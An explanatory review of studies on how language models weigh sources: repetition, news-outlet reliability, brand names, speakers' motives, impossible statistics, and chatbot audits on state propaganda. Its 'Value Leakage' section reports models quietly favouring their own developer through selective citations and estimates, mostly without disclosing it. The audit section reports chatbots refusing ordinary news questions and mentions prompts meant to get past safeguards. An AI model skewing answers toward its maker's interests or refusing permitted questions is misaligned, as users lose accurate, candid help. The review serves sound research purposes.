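People similarly tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces the research to a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Most of these studies didn't check whether repetition also raises other ratings, such as how likeable or important a statement seems. In simulated social media, the effects of repetition differed between language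 models.

Repetition during training also affects what models believe. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how duplicated news misleads models, cites work by Churina and colleagues (2025), who continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on text with a growing share of false claims. The models' beliefs flipped much more often as that share rose.

### Training a model to ignore copies

One remedy is to instruct the model to assess each source's credibility. Schuster and colleagues tried this with an instruction that ended "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It helped every family of models, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

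Another remedy is to delete the copies before the model reads them. That would be easy with identical tables, but newspapers rewrite what they copy. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, text-similarity programs don't solve the problem because they score independent reports of an event nearly as high as rewrites of the original. A filter strict enough to remove the rewrites would therefore also remove the independent reports.

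Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a model to give the same answer with and without the copy. They used two versions of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. The "teacher" stays fixed and sees each table once. The "student" sees the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and training adjusts it to match the teacher's probabilities. The quantity that training reduces is

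loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without a repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with a repeat)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term teaches the student to ignore the copy, and the first keeps its other answers where they were. The researchers trained on conflicts between newspapers and private people, then tested on government and social media sources, which the student had not met in training. During the test they also added an instruction to consider each source's credibility.

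In comparisons between a government source and no source, training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The preference for government without repetition fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the trained model kept 72.5% of it. In comparisons between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 to 7.2 points, while the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

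This is a good result for a method that takes less than an hour on one graphics card, but it comes from a single small model and combines the effects of training and the added instruction. The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, so a model that gave ministries too much weight would continue to do so. After training, the model's answers depended less on whether two users appeared in the same table or in separate ones. That is right if one user copied the date from the other, but a loss if each found it independently, and the test provided no information to distinguish these cases.

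### 132 real news outlets

Real news outlets differ in how often they are right, and a good assistant would take this into account. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. Then they told it what figure a news site had given and asked, "What do you think now?" The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, so four in five claims were false.

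The 132 news sites included 22 for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels. The reliability scores combined several existing sets of ratings, which broadly agreed. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials across 13 models.

They judged the models by three principles, which they call axioms:

- **Source discernment:** a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
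- **Truth discernment:** it should change its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its own first answer was.
- **Correct defence:** if its first answer was right, it should keep it when a source contradicts it.

The score for source discernment is the correlation between the size of the change and the source's reliability. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of the change and the improvement on offer:

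improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Africa has 54 countries. If a model first answers 50 and a source gives 53, the model's error is 4 and the source's is 1, so the improvement is 4 − 1 = 3. If the source gives 40, the improvement is 4 − 14 = −10, and the model should change its answer less. Correct defence is the share of right answers that a model keeps after being given a false claim.

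| Measure | Lowest of 13 models | Highest of 13 models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | 0.019 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.032 |
| Truth discernment | −0.25 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Correct defence | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

No model gave much weight to a site's reliability. The models responded about twice as strongly to its popularity, but both correlations were small (0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability). Larger and newer models were generally better at truth discernment and at keeping correct answers, but not at source discernment, where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o.

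The correlation probably slightly understates how well the models weigh reliability. How far a model moves depends heavily on how far the claim is from its first answer, so even a model that weighed reliability perfectly would score well below 1. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing claims about the same question with the same distortion. The more reliable source produced the larger change 51 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting ties as half pulls this figure towards 50%, but a strong effect is still unlikely.

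Scores for correct defence need a different caution, because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly. A model also has no guarantee that its first answer was right, so some loss of confidence is sensible when a very reliable source contradicts it.

The models might also have been discounting hearsay, since they had only the user's word for what the site had said. The researchers checked this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by telling each model that it had searched the web and found the claim itself. Source discernment stayed close to zero.

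The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025. The others included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several older GPT models. Nobody has yet run this test on the models released since, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, so later models may still have the problem.

### Ratings that models give and barely use

Models seem to fail at source discernment both when they misjudge a site's reliability and when they judge it correctly but don't use that judgement in their answers. In one version of the test, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked each model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its new answer. The ratings correlated moderately well with the professional scores (0.41).

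Asking for a rating also raised source discernment, but only to 0.089. It was 0.46 when measured against the model's own ratings instead of the professional ones. So the models followed their own opinions of the sites to some extent, and those opinions were partly wrong. The researchers treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings. That surely explains part of the gap, but no model could have reached 1, for the reason above. The models also rated the sites after seeing the claim, so an absurd figure may have lowered both the rating and the change.

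Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues also found mismatches with their invented sources. When they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favoured the same source as in the conflict test, and more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the preference reversed.

Other instructions helped with particular failings. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to check whether their original answer had been correct, the models kept more of their right answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment. Telling models to treat the task as Bayesian updating, giving more weight to more reliable sources, improved source discernment but made them change their answers too readily, including correct ones. A developer who wants all three improvements will have to do more than add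 a sentence to the prompt, though asking for a reliability rating first takes little effort.

The researchers surveyed 299 American chatbot users, and between 84% and 96% agreed with each of the three principles. Between 74% and 88% said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke one. The agreement isn't surprising, since it would be odd to disagree that a chatbot should give more weight to reliable sources. The survey doesn't show that users would notice when a chatbot failed to do this.

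### How both results can be true

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. Each model ranked the invented types of source consistently but scored below 0.03 for source discernment with real news sites. So the difference between the studies' results comes from the tests and not just the choice of models.

A model can rank sources consistently without having strong preferences. Gemma 3 4B originally favoured government over social media by just 3.4 points, and a model with a three-point preference in every comparison could still have a perfectly consistent ranking. A source's type is also easy to tell from a name like "Civil Registry", but a model can't tell that one news site makes more mistakes than another unless it has learned something about both.

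The models also had different information to work with in each case. In the invented conflicts, the two tables were equally plausible and the only real difference between them was the source, so even a weak preference for one source could decide the answer. With the real news sites, a model had its own answer to compare with the claim, which could be three times too high. The source was then only one of several considerations, and the models gave it very little weight.

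### Familiar names

A familiar name can matter a great deal when models choose between items rather than between facts. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning story about each of 3,855 news events and asked them to pick one. Swapping the outlets' names between the stories noticeably changed the picks, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even when those names were attached to stories from right-leaning outlets. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect.

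A model's preference can depend more on a source's name than on the organisation behind it. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the organisation's handle on X. A model might likewise favour a ministry less when its web address is unfamiliar, and favour an impostor more when its name is convincing.

Newer models also favour some sources over others. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and the agent picked only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the typical agent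 picked the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time.

Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products and labelled the products with made-up shop names. One shop had the better product in 80% of the examples. Afterwards, when two products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time. When the shop had the better product in only half the examples, the models showed no preference. The models were never rewarded for trusting the shop, but they could use its name as a shortcut to the right answer.

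### Where the preference sits

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) looked for such a preference inside vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of short news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". Of the probability shared between "yes" and "no", Qwen2.5-VL-7B put more than 99% on "yes" for the New York Times and about 1% for the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. Its ranking of the eight outlets mostly matched professional ratings, although it rated the Daily Mail too highly.

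The model processes its input in 28 layers. To find where a newspaper's name affects the model's verdict on credibility, the researchers copied the model's internal state at one layer from a run with one newspaper's name into a run with another's, then checked whether the answer changed to match the first run's. Copying had almost no effect up to about layer 17. The effect appeared at layer 19 and became clear by layer 21, roughly two-thirds of the way through, and a model from a different family showed it at about the same relative depth. The name is detectable in earlier layers, but it starts to determine the verdict only around layer 19.

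The researchers then varied the evidence in the articles. Some versions cited named people and public records, while others gave the same facts but relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The newspaper's name affected the verdict about 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. The probability of a "yes" was about 83% for a badly sourced article under a trusted name and about 27% for a well-sourced one under a distrusted name. When asked only whether the article cited specific sources, the model answered correctly whatever the name, so it could recognise good evidence.

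Liao and Cao call this deference to the source. However, their main question asked about the *news source*, and one weak article doesn't stop the New York Times from being a credible source. Part of the 1.8 may therefore reflect a sensible answer to that question. The preference persisted under other wordings, but its size changed.

An authority quoted inside the article had almost no effect, about 0.08 times that of the evidence, which is a more worrying result for official claims. If text assistants behave the same way, they would treat a ministry's claim in a respected newspaper as being as credible as the newspaper, and the fact that it came from the ministry would make almost no difference.

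The researchers also found two ways to weaken the preference. Adjusting the model's internal state along the direction that represents credibility reduced the effect of the name by 41%. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced it by 89%. This seems at odds with what Khan and colleagues found, possibly because they only told models what not to do, and not what to use instead.

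### A birth date and a housing target

Preferring government sources is reasonable when the question is Sarah Kim's date of birth, because a civil registry's job is to record births and it gains nothing from getting one wrong. The same preference is risky when a housing ministry announces that it has met its own target, because the ministry wants people to believe it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the registry would give 15 October 1986 with probability 0.99 if that were her birthday, and 0.01 if her birthday were the rival date. The likelihood ratio is 99, so a reader who starts at 50% ends at 99%. If the ministry's announcement is no better evidence than the steel company's, the same reader starts at 50% on the target and ends at only 61%. A model that added 25 points for any government source would put both claims at 75%, which is too low for the birthday and too high for the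 target.

Neither of the two main studies separates these cases. Schuster and colleagues paired each kind of subject with a relevant government office, such as a person with a civil registry, and no office reported on its own performance. They also averaged over all the facts in the tables, including some on which a registry has no special authority, such as hair colour and political affiliation. Ashkinaze and colleagues used only news sites as sources.

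The shop experiment suggests how a model might come to treat the two cases alike. Most official text in training data may well be routine, accurate material such as registers, timetables and monthly statistics. If the label "government" accompanies the right answer often enough, a model could learn to rely on it even when a ministry is describing its own success.

Models can adjust their preferences for sources to the subject, at least in some fields. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the paper was about medicine and 19% when it was about computer vision. But this adjustment favours expertise, so a model that only matched sources to subjects would trust the housing ministry most about its own housing target.

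## Do models discount sources that have something to gain?

A reader judging what the housing ministry says about its own target has to consider the ministry's knowledge and motives separately. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this. The term in the title means alertness to the risk that other people will misinform us.

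Sperber and colleagues describe a reliable informant as competent, so she has genuine information, and benevolent, so she intends to share it. In one of their examples, Joan is usually worth believing about Japanese prints, but a buyer should be more careful if the print is hers. She still knows as much about prints, but she has a reason to praise the one she is selling. Sperber and colleagues consider motive the bigger problem, because other people are wrong no more often than we are, but their interests rarely match ours exactly.

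Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, which makes it different from distrust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people pass close to each other without fear because everyone is keeping an eye out. They also separate vigilance towards a source from vigilance towards the content of a message, such as noticing that its numbers can't be right. Children have some of this ability by the age of four, when they can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. Adults also apply it to institutions. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), which examines vigilance in AI agents, people find research less credible when they learn that it was privately funded.

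### How much should a bonus matter?

*A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how a listener should treat advice from someone with a stake. It introduces the model with the example of a defendant, who gains from an acquittal whether or not he is guilty, and an eyewitness, who usually gains little either way.

The model starts with the speaker. If the listener acts on the advice, both of them may get something out of it, and the speaker weighs the two rewards:

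joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The weight λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, which ranges from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker assumes that the listener will naively follow advice, and usually picks the advice with the highest joint reward. The real listener knows how the speaker chooses, so she compares how likely the speaker would be to give this advice if the action were good for her with how likely it would be if the action were bad.

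Suppose she is choosing between two credit cards. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and she has no idea which is which. Someone recommends card A, and may receive a bonus, also worth 1, if she signs up for it. All the numbers here are invented. The probability that the speaker recommends A is

P(recommends A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5*d*))

where *d* is the joint reward from A minus the joint reward from B, and the 5 sets how consistently the speaker picks the better option.

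Without a bonus, *d* for a stranger with a benevolence of 0.2 is 0.2 if A is the better card and −0.2 if B is. The stranger therefore recommends A with probability 73% if A is better and 27% if B is. The bonus adds 0.8 to *d* in both cases, which raises these probabilities to 99% and 95%, so the recommendation is almost useless for telling which card is better. The table also includes a close friend with a benevolence of 0.8.

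| Who recommends card A | Bonus | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Listener's belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | No | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Stranger | Yes | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Friend | No | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Friend | Yes | 99% | 5% | 95% |

The bonus lowers the listener's belief in the stranger's advice by 22 points and in the friend's by only 3. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The bonus is enough to explain the stranger's advice, so the listener no longer needs to suppose that the card is good. In the steel example, the company's stake entered the calculation through the 0.60 probability that it would announce a fall that hadn't happened. This model derives such a probability from the speaker's incentives and benevolence.

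People's judgements follow the model closely. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 American adults judged recommendations from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner who would receive $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, or judged similar cases with doctors or estate agents. Across the 16 combinations in each scenario, average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. A simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, predicted people's answers about as well.

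A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations by giving the listener a share of the speaker's reward. For example, the card company now split the bonus between the person who recommended the card and the person who signed up. A larger bonus made people trust the advice more, which the rational model predicts and the crude rule does not.

A source's stake in being believed is a reason for doubt only if the source would gain even if its claim were false. A railway gains when passengers believe its timetable, but only if the trains run at those times. A housing ministry gains when voters believe it met its target, whether or not it did. A model that had learned to distrust every source with an incentive would wrongly discount the timetable.

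### Advice, answers and bonuses

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models three tests of this kind of vigilance. In the first, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in a picture, and the second player had a harder version of each picture. After making a first guess, the second player saw either the first player's advice, which could be dishonest, or the first player's actual guess, which the researchers presented as "spied".

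GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing both roles, moved further towards spied guesses than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the two players shared the winnings than when they competed. When they reasoned in writing first, they moved much further towards both. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way, while people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied guesses. Wu and colleagues see a risk that reasoning makes models too trusting. But the models' first guesses were mostly wrong and the other player had an easier picture, so large changes may have been sensible.

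The second test used the credit card scenario and two others, one about a doctor whom a drug company had paid and one about an estate agent on commission. Each language model rated the advice from all 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. It also rated how benevolent each adviser was and how much each incentive would benefit them. Wu and colleagues put those ratings into the rational model to check whether a language model's judgements of the advice followed from its own opinions of the advisers.

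| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The four large models that answer without extended reasoning did well, and three smaller ones did worse. The reasoning models' results were mixed. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when the researchers addressed DeepSeek-R1 as the person receiving the advice, but −0.14 when a user described advice they had received, which is the situation an assistant normally faces. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may not have this weakness.

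A high correlation also doesn't mean the discount is the right size. A model that cut its trust by 2 points where people cut theirs by 20 could have a perfect correlation if it discounted the same advisers most. And the test made the motive hard to miss, because every question stated the size of the payment and the model answered all 16 versions in one conversation. Companies seldom mention in a press release what they gain if readers believe it.

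### 300 sponsored videos

The third test was closer to ordinary use. Wu and colleagues took 300 paid promotions from YouTube videos and removed the brand names from the transcripts. In separate conversations, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much it cared about its viewers. The correlation between the models' product ratings and the rational model's predictions fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

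The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives." The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and significantly in eight. In the best result, GPT-4o's correlation rose from about zero to 0.31, still far below the 0.91 it reached in the credit card test.

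Long transcripts seem to be part of the problem. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one version of the test was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero for the longest. A long promotion contains many details about the product, and the model may fail to account for the speaker being paid.

These correlations probably make the models look worse than they are. Every promotion was paid, so the incentives varied less than in the credit card test, where they ranged from nothing to $1,000. A narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The rational model also leaves out what the speaker says about the product, which a good judge would consider. Wu and colleagues had no human ratings of the promotions, so it's unclear how well people would have done.

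### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Official reports are usually more technical than YouTube promotions. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether technical evidence persuades models even when its numbers are impossible. In one of their three scenarios, an investment team discusses what share of customers a software company keeps. The AI assistant reads the chat, which contains estimates from a senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and an analyst on the team. It then has to give a single figure.

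The researchers varied how the analyst presented the estimate. The analyst might state only a number, or add a suitable method, with or without statistics. In other versions the statistics were impossible, or the method was technical jargon that didn't fit the task. They measured the analyst's influence with an index:

influence = (model's answer − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

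If the others average 82%, the analyst claims 49% and the model answers 55%, the analyst's influence is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82. A model that ignored the analyst would score 0, and one that adopted the analyst's figure would score 1.

The impossible statistic in this scenario was a margin of error. The analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customer accounts had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) of 74.97% to 75.03%. Chance alone makes a sample of that size much less precise:

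1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

The margin should be about 1.7 percentage points either way, but the analyst reported 0.03. A margin that small would require a sample of around 8 million accounts.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, reviewed such claims on their own. Each identified the impossible margin in at least 95% of its reviews. They identified an impossible correlation in a public health scenario less consistently, and they rarely spotted the flaw in a marketing scenario, which takes specialist knowledge to recognise. They also criticised every valid claim they were shown, so Pradhan and Goley gave credit only for naming the specific flaw.

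In the group chat, the same models mostly accepted the impossible figures. When the analyst alone disagreed with the group, adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence, and adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. The impossible statistics should not have increased it at all, and arguably should have made the models trust the analyst less. The models did, however, give little weight to jargon that didn't fit the task.

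Some models endorsed the analyst even after noticing the flaw. Five of the six show their reasoning, and in the customer scenario these five questioned the impossible margin in 12 to 29% of cases. In roughly half to three-quarters of those cases, they still endorsed the analyst. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then chose the analyst's figure as the "most methodologically rigorous".

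Models sometimes shift their estimates towards any precise number they see, which might have explained the results. To rule this out, Pradhan and Goley asked which source the models would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst who gave impossible statistics 76 to 100% of the time, and the analyst who gave a bare number 7 to 36% of the time.

### A checklist that names the flaw

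Telling the models to think critically about all sources made almost no difference. A more specific instruction was to check things such as whether the reported precision fits the sample size and whether a correlation exceeds what such data allow, and to give less weight to any source that failed. The table shows the analyst's average influence across the three scenarios, calculated from the researchers' figures.

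| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

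Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist made models more sceptical of all statistics without helping them tell valid ones from impossible ones. That fairly describes much of the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which valid statistics lost about 40% of their influence. But the conclusion seems too strong for the results as a whole. The gap between valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models, from at most 0.10 without the checklist to at least 0.11 with it. GPT-5.4 came closest to what a developer would want, because its trust in impossible figures nearly halved while its trust in valid ones barely changed. Two models gave the analyst more weight whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

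The checklist most likely lowered trust in sound figures because models find faults when asked to look for them, as they did when they criticised every valid claim in isolation. A model that becomes suspicious but can't tell which figure deserves it will trust all of them less. The checklist was also unrealistically good, because the researchers wrote it knowing which flaws were there. A developer writing instructions for an assistant wouldn't know that in advance.

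### What the model represents

The researchers looked for the missing distinction inside two of the models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's internal numbers. A probe trained on one scenario and tested on another should succeed only if the model represents the same distinction in both. Its score is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is always right.

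A probe for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The statistics probe scored much higher, at 0.87 and 0.88, when the models saw each claim alone. Those two scores are inflated, though, because they count a probe that is reliably wrong as a success. In some pairs of scenarios the internal signal pointed in opposite directions, so the models may not have had a general idea of "impossible".

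The results fit the models' behaviour well. In the group chat, the two models seem to encode the kind of analysis in the text and whether it includes numbers, but not whether the numbers make sense. Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from training text, in which good methods usually accompany good evidence and published statistics are nearly always consistent. They can't rule out a weaker signal that their probes missed.

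### Hints of a conflict of interest

The group chat experiment also included disclosures of conflicts of interest, with results reported in an appendix. Disclosure raised the analyst's influence by only 0.018 on average. Replacing a bare number with a suitable method and valid statistics changed that influence by 0.445, about 25 times as much.

These results are weak evidence that models ignore conflicts of interest, partly because the disclosures were very brief. One was "Same model I built when I sourced them", from which a reader has to infer that the analyst had brought the deal to the firm and wanted it to go ahead. In the public health scenario, one supposed disclosure was that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier surge two weeks before the state's own monitoring did, which is a good reason to trust the analyst more. In some versions, the researchers also disclosed conflicts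 for the bank and the customer, which would be a good reason to give the analyst more weight. Their average combines all of these disclosures.

Together with the work of Wu and colleagues, the result suggests that models use a source's motive when the text states it and mostly overlook it when they have to infer it. In official self-reports, the motive usually has to be inferred. A ministry doesn't explain in its press release, for example, that the minister's job depends on meeting the target.

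### Questions about the model's own developer

An assistant may have a stake when the question is about the company that made it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing only the company named in a question. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

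In another test, a user with an interesting job was offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One paper, on how employees can reshape their own jobs, makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic and might leave. Each citation could be accurate, so a reader who checked them one by one would not notice the bias.

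In the job test, most models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1% of their answers or reasoning summaries. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer. In the investment test, Claude models often mentioned a conflict but rarely disclosed that it had affected their estimates.

Betley and colleagues describe the effects in favour of the developer as small. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than the others. A neutral result is also hard to interpret, since the model may be controlling a preference or may never have had one. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not favour Anthropic's interests when helping users, so the bias is probably unintended.

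None of these tests had a model judge a claim by its own developer. That would be a natural next experiment, because AI companies regularly publish long technical reports on the safety and performance of their own products. An assistant summarising its developer's report has to judge a self-report written in technical language, and may also be biased towards a particular answer.

### A steel company's technical report

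Suppose the steel company backs up its 40% figure with a 60-page report that describes the sensors in each chimney, the calibration method and a narrow margin of error. The group chat results suggest that the report would make an assistant considerably more likely to accept the figure, perhaps even if the margin of error were impossible. The company's stake would have little effect unless the user or the developer pointed it out.

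If a consultant could produce those 60 pages whether or not emissions had fallen, the pages add no evidence, and belief stays at 61%. They are worth more if they contain something outsiders can check, such as hourly readings that a university could compare with its own, because a false report would then be risky.

A report's omissions can matter more, as they do when a company publishes nothing. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), weak evidence for a claim can count against it if the speaker would have shown stronger evidence had it existed. Suppose the steel company would have published an independent audit with probability 0.50 if emissions had fallen, and 0.05 if they had not. The missing audit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the reader's belief that emissions fell from 61% to 45%. The reader is now less confident than before the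 company announced anything. A missing audit would mean much less from a firm that couldn't easily pay for one.

An assistant could handle such a report better by checking the important figures one at a time before weighing the sources. Models did this well when they saw a claim alone, although Pradhan and Goley didn't test whether doing it first would improve the final answer. Each question would have to be narrow, such as what margin of error 2,400 accounts allow, because a model asked only to find problems will find them in any report. The assistant would also need to ask who gains if the figure is false and nobody finds out, since the report is unlikely to include that information.

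## What do assistants in use do with government claims?

Laboratory experiments suggest that models favour official sources and often overlook those sources' motives, but most use invented sources and tidy questions. Auditors instead question the chatbots and search engines that people use, and grade the answers.

Audits of assistants often combine three failures in one grade. Suppose the Russian defence ministry announces that its troops have taken a Ukrainian village. If they haven't, an assistant that says they have is repeating a falsehood. An assistant that links to the news agency TASS without mentioning that the Russian state owns it is hiding the story's origin. And an assistant that writes "Russia has taken the village" on the ministry's word alone has dropped the attribution, which is a fault even if the troops are there. Most audits look for repeated falsehoods, several count links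 to state media, and very few check attribution.

### Fifteen false stories

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested six chatbots (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?" They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web, and collected 180 answers.

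The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or the sourcing accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete fail, and anything in between was "muddled". For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

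NPR also ran the questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines, despite this generous standard. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's mostly failed, but they appeared for fewer than half the questions, so that result is based on few answers.

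Google and DuckDuckGo objected that few people ask such questions. This is fair, but it limits the result's scope more than it undermines the result, because NPR measured what happens when someone asks about a false story, not how often people ask.

Checking whether an answer attributes a claim isn't enough, because the attribution can be wrong. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI gave one of the muddled answers. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph. ChatGPT did much better with a petition against Taiwan's president, attributing the reported number of signatures to "Chinese state media and affiliated accounts".

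### Did chatbots improve in a year?

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, ten AI tools gave false information in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate in the other test was lower, at about a quarter, but the two tests differ too much to establish that chatbots have improved.

The 2025 audit included Inflection (57%) and Perplexity (47%), which NPR didn't test. It also used a third kind of prompt, malicious prompts, in which the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. Suppose chatbots failed on 25% of neutral and leading prompts and 55% of malicious ones. With equal numbers of all three, the average would be 35%, and leaving out the malicious prompts would lower it to 25%.

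Refusals also complicate the comparison. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, which kept their rate of false answers low, and by August 2025 they answered everything. But when NewsGuard measures failures to debunk, refusing to answer raises the failure rate. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

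The results from mid-2026 agree with each other. In another NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), 11 tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. So a user who asks a typical English question about a false story from one of these governments seems to get a poor answer about a quarter of the time.

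### Links to state media

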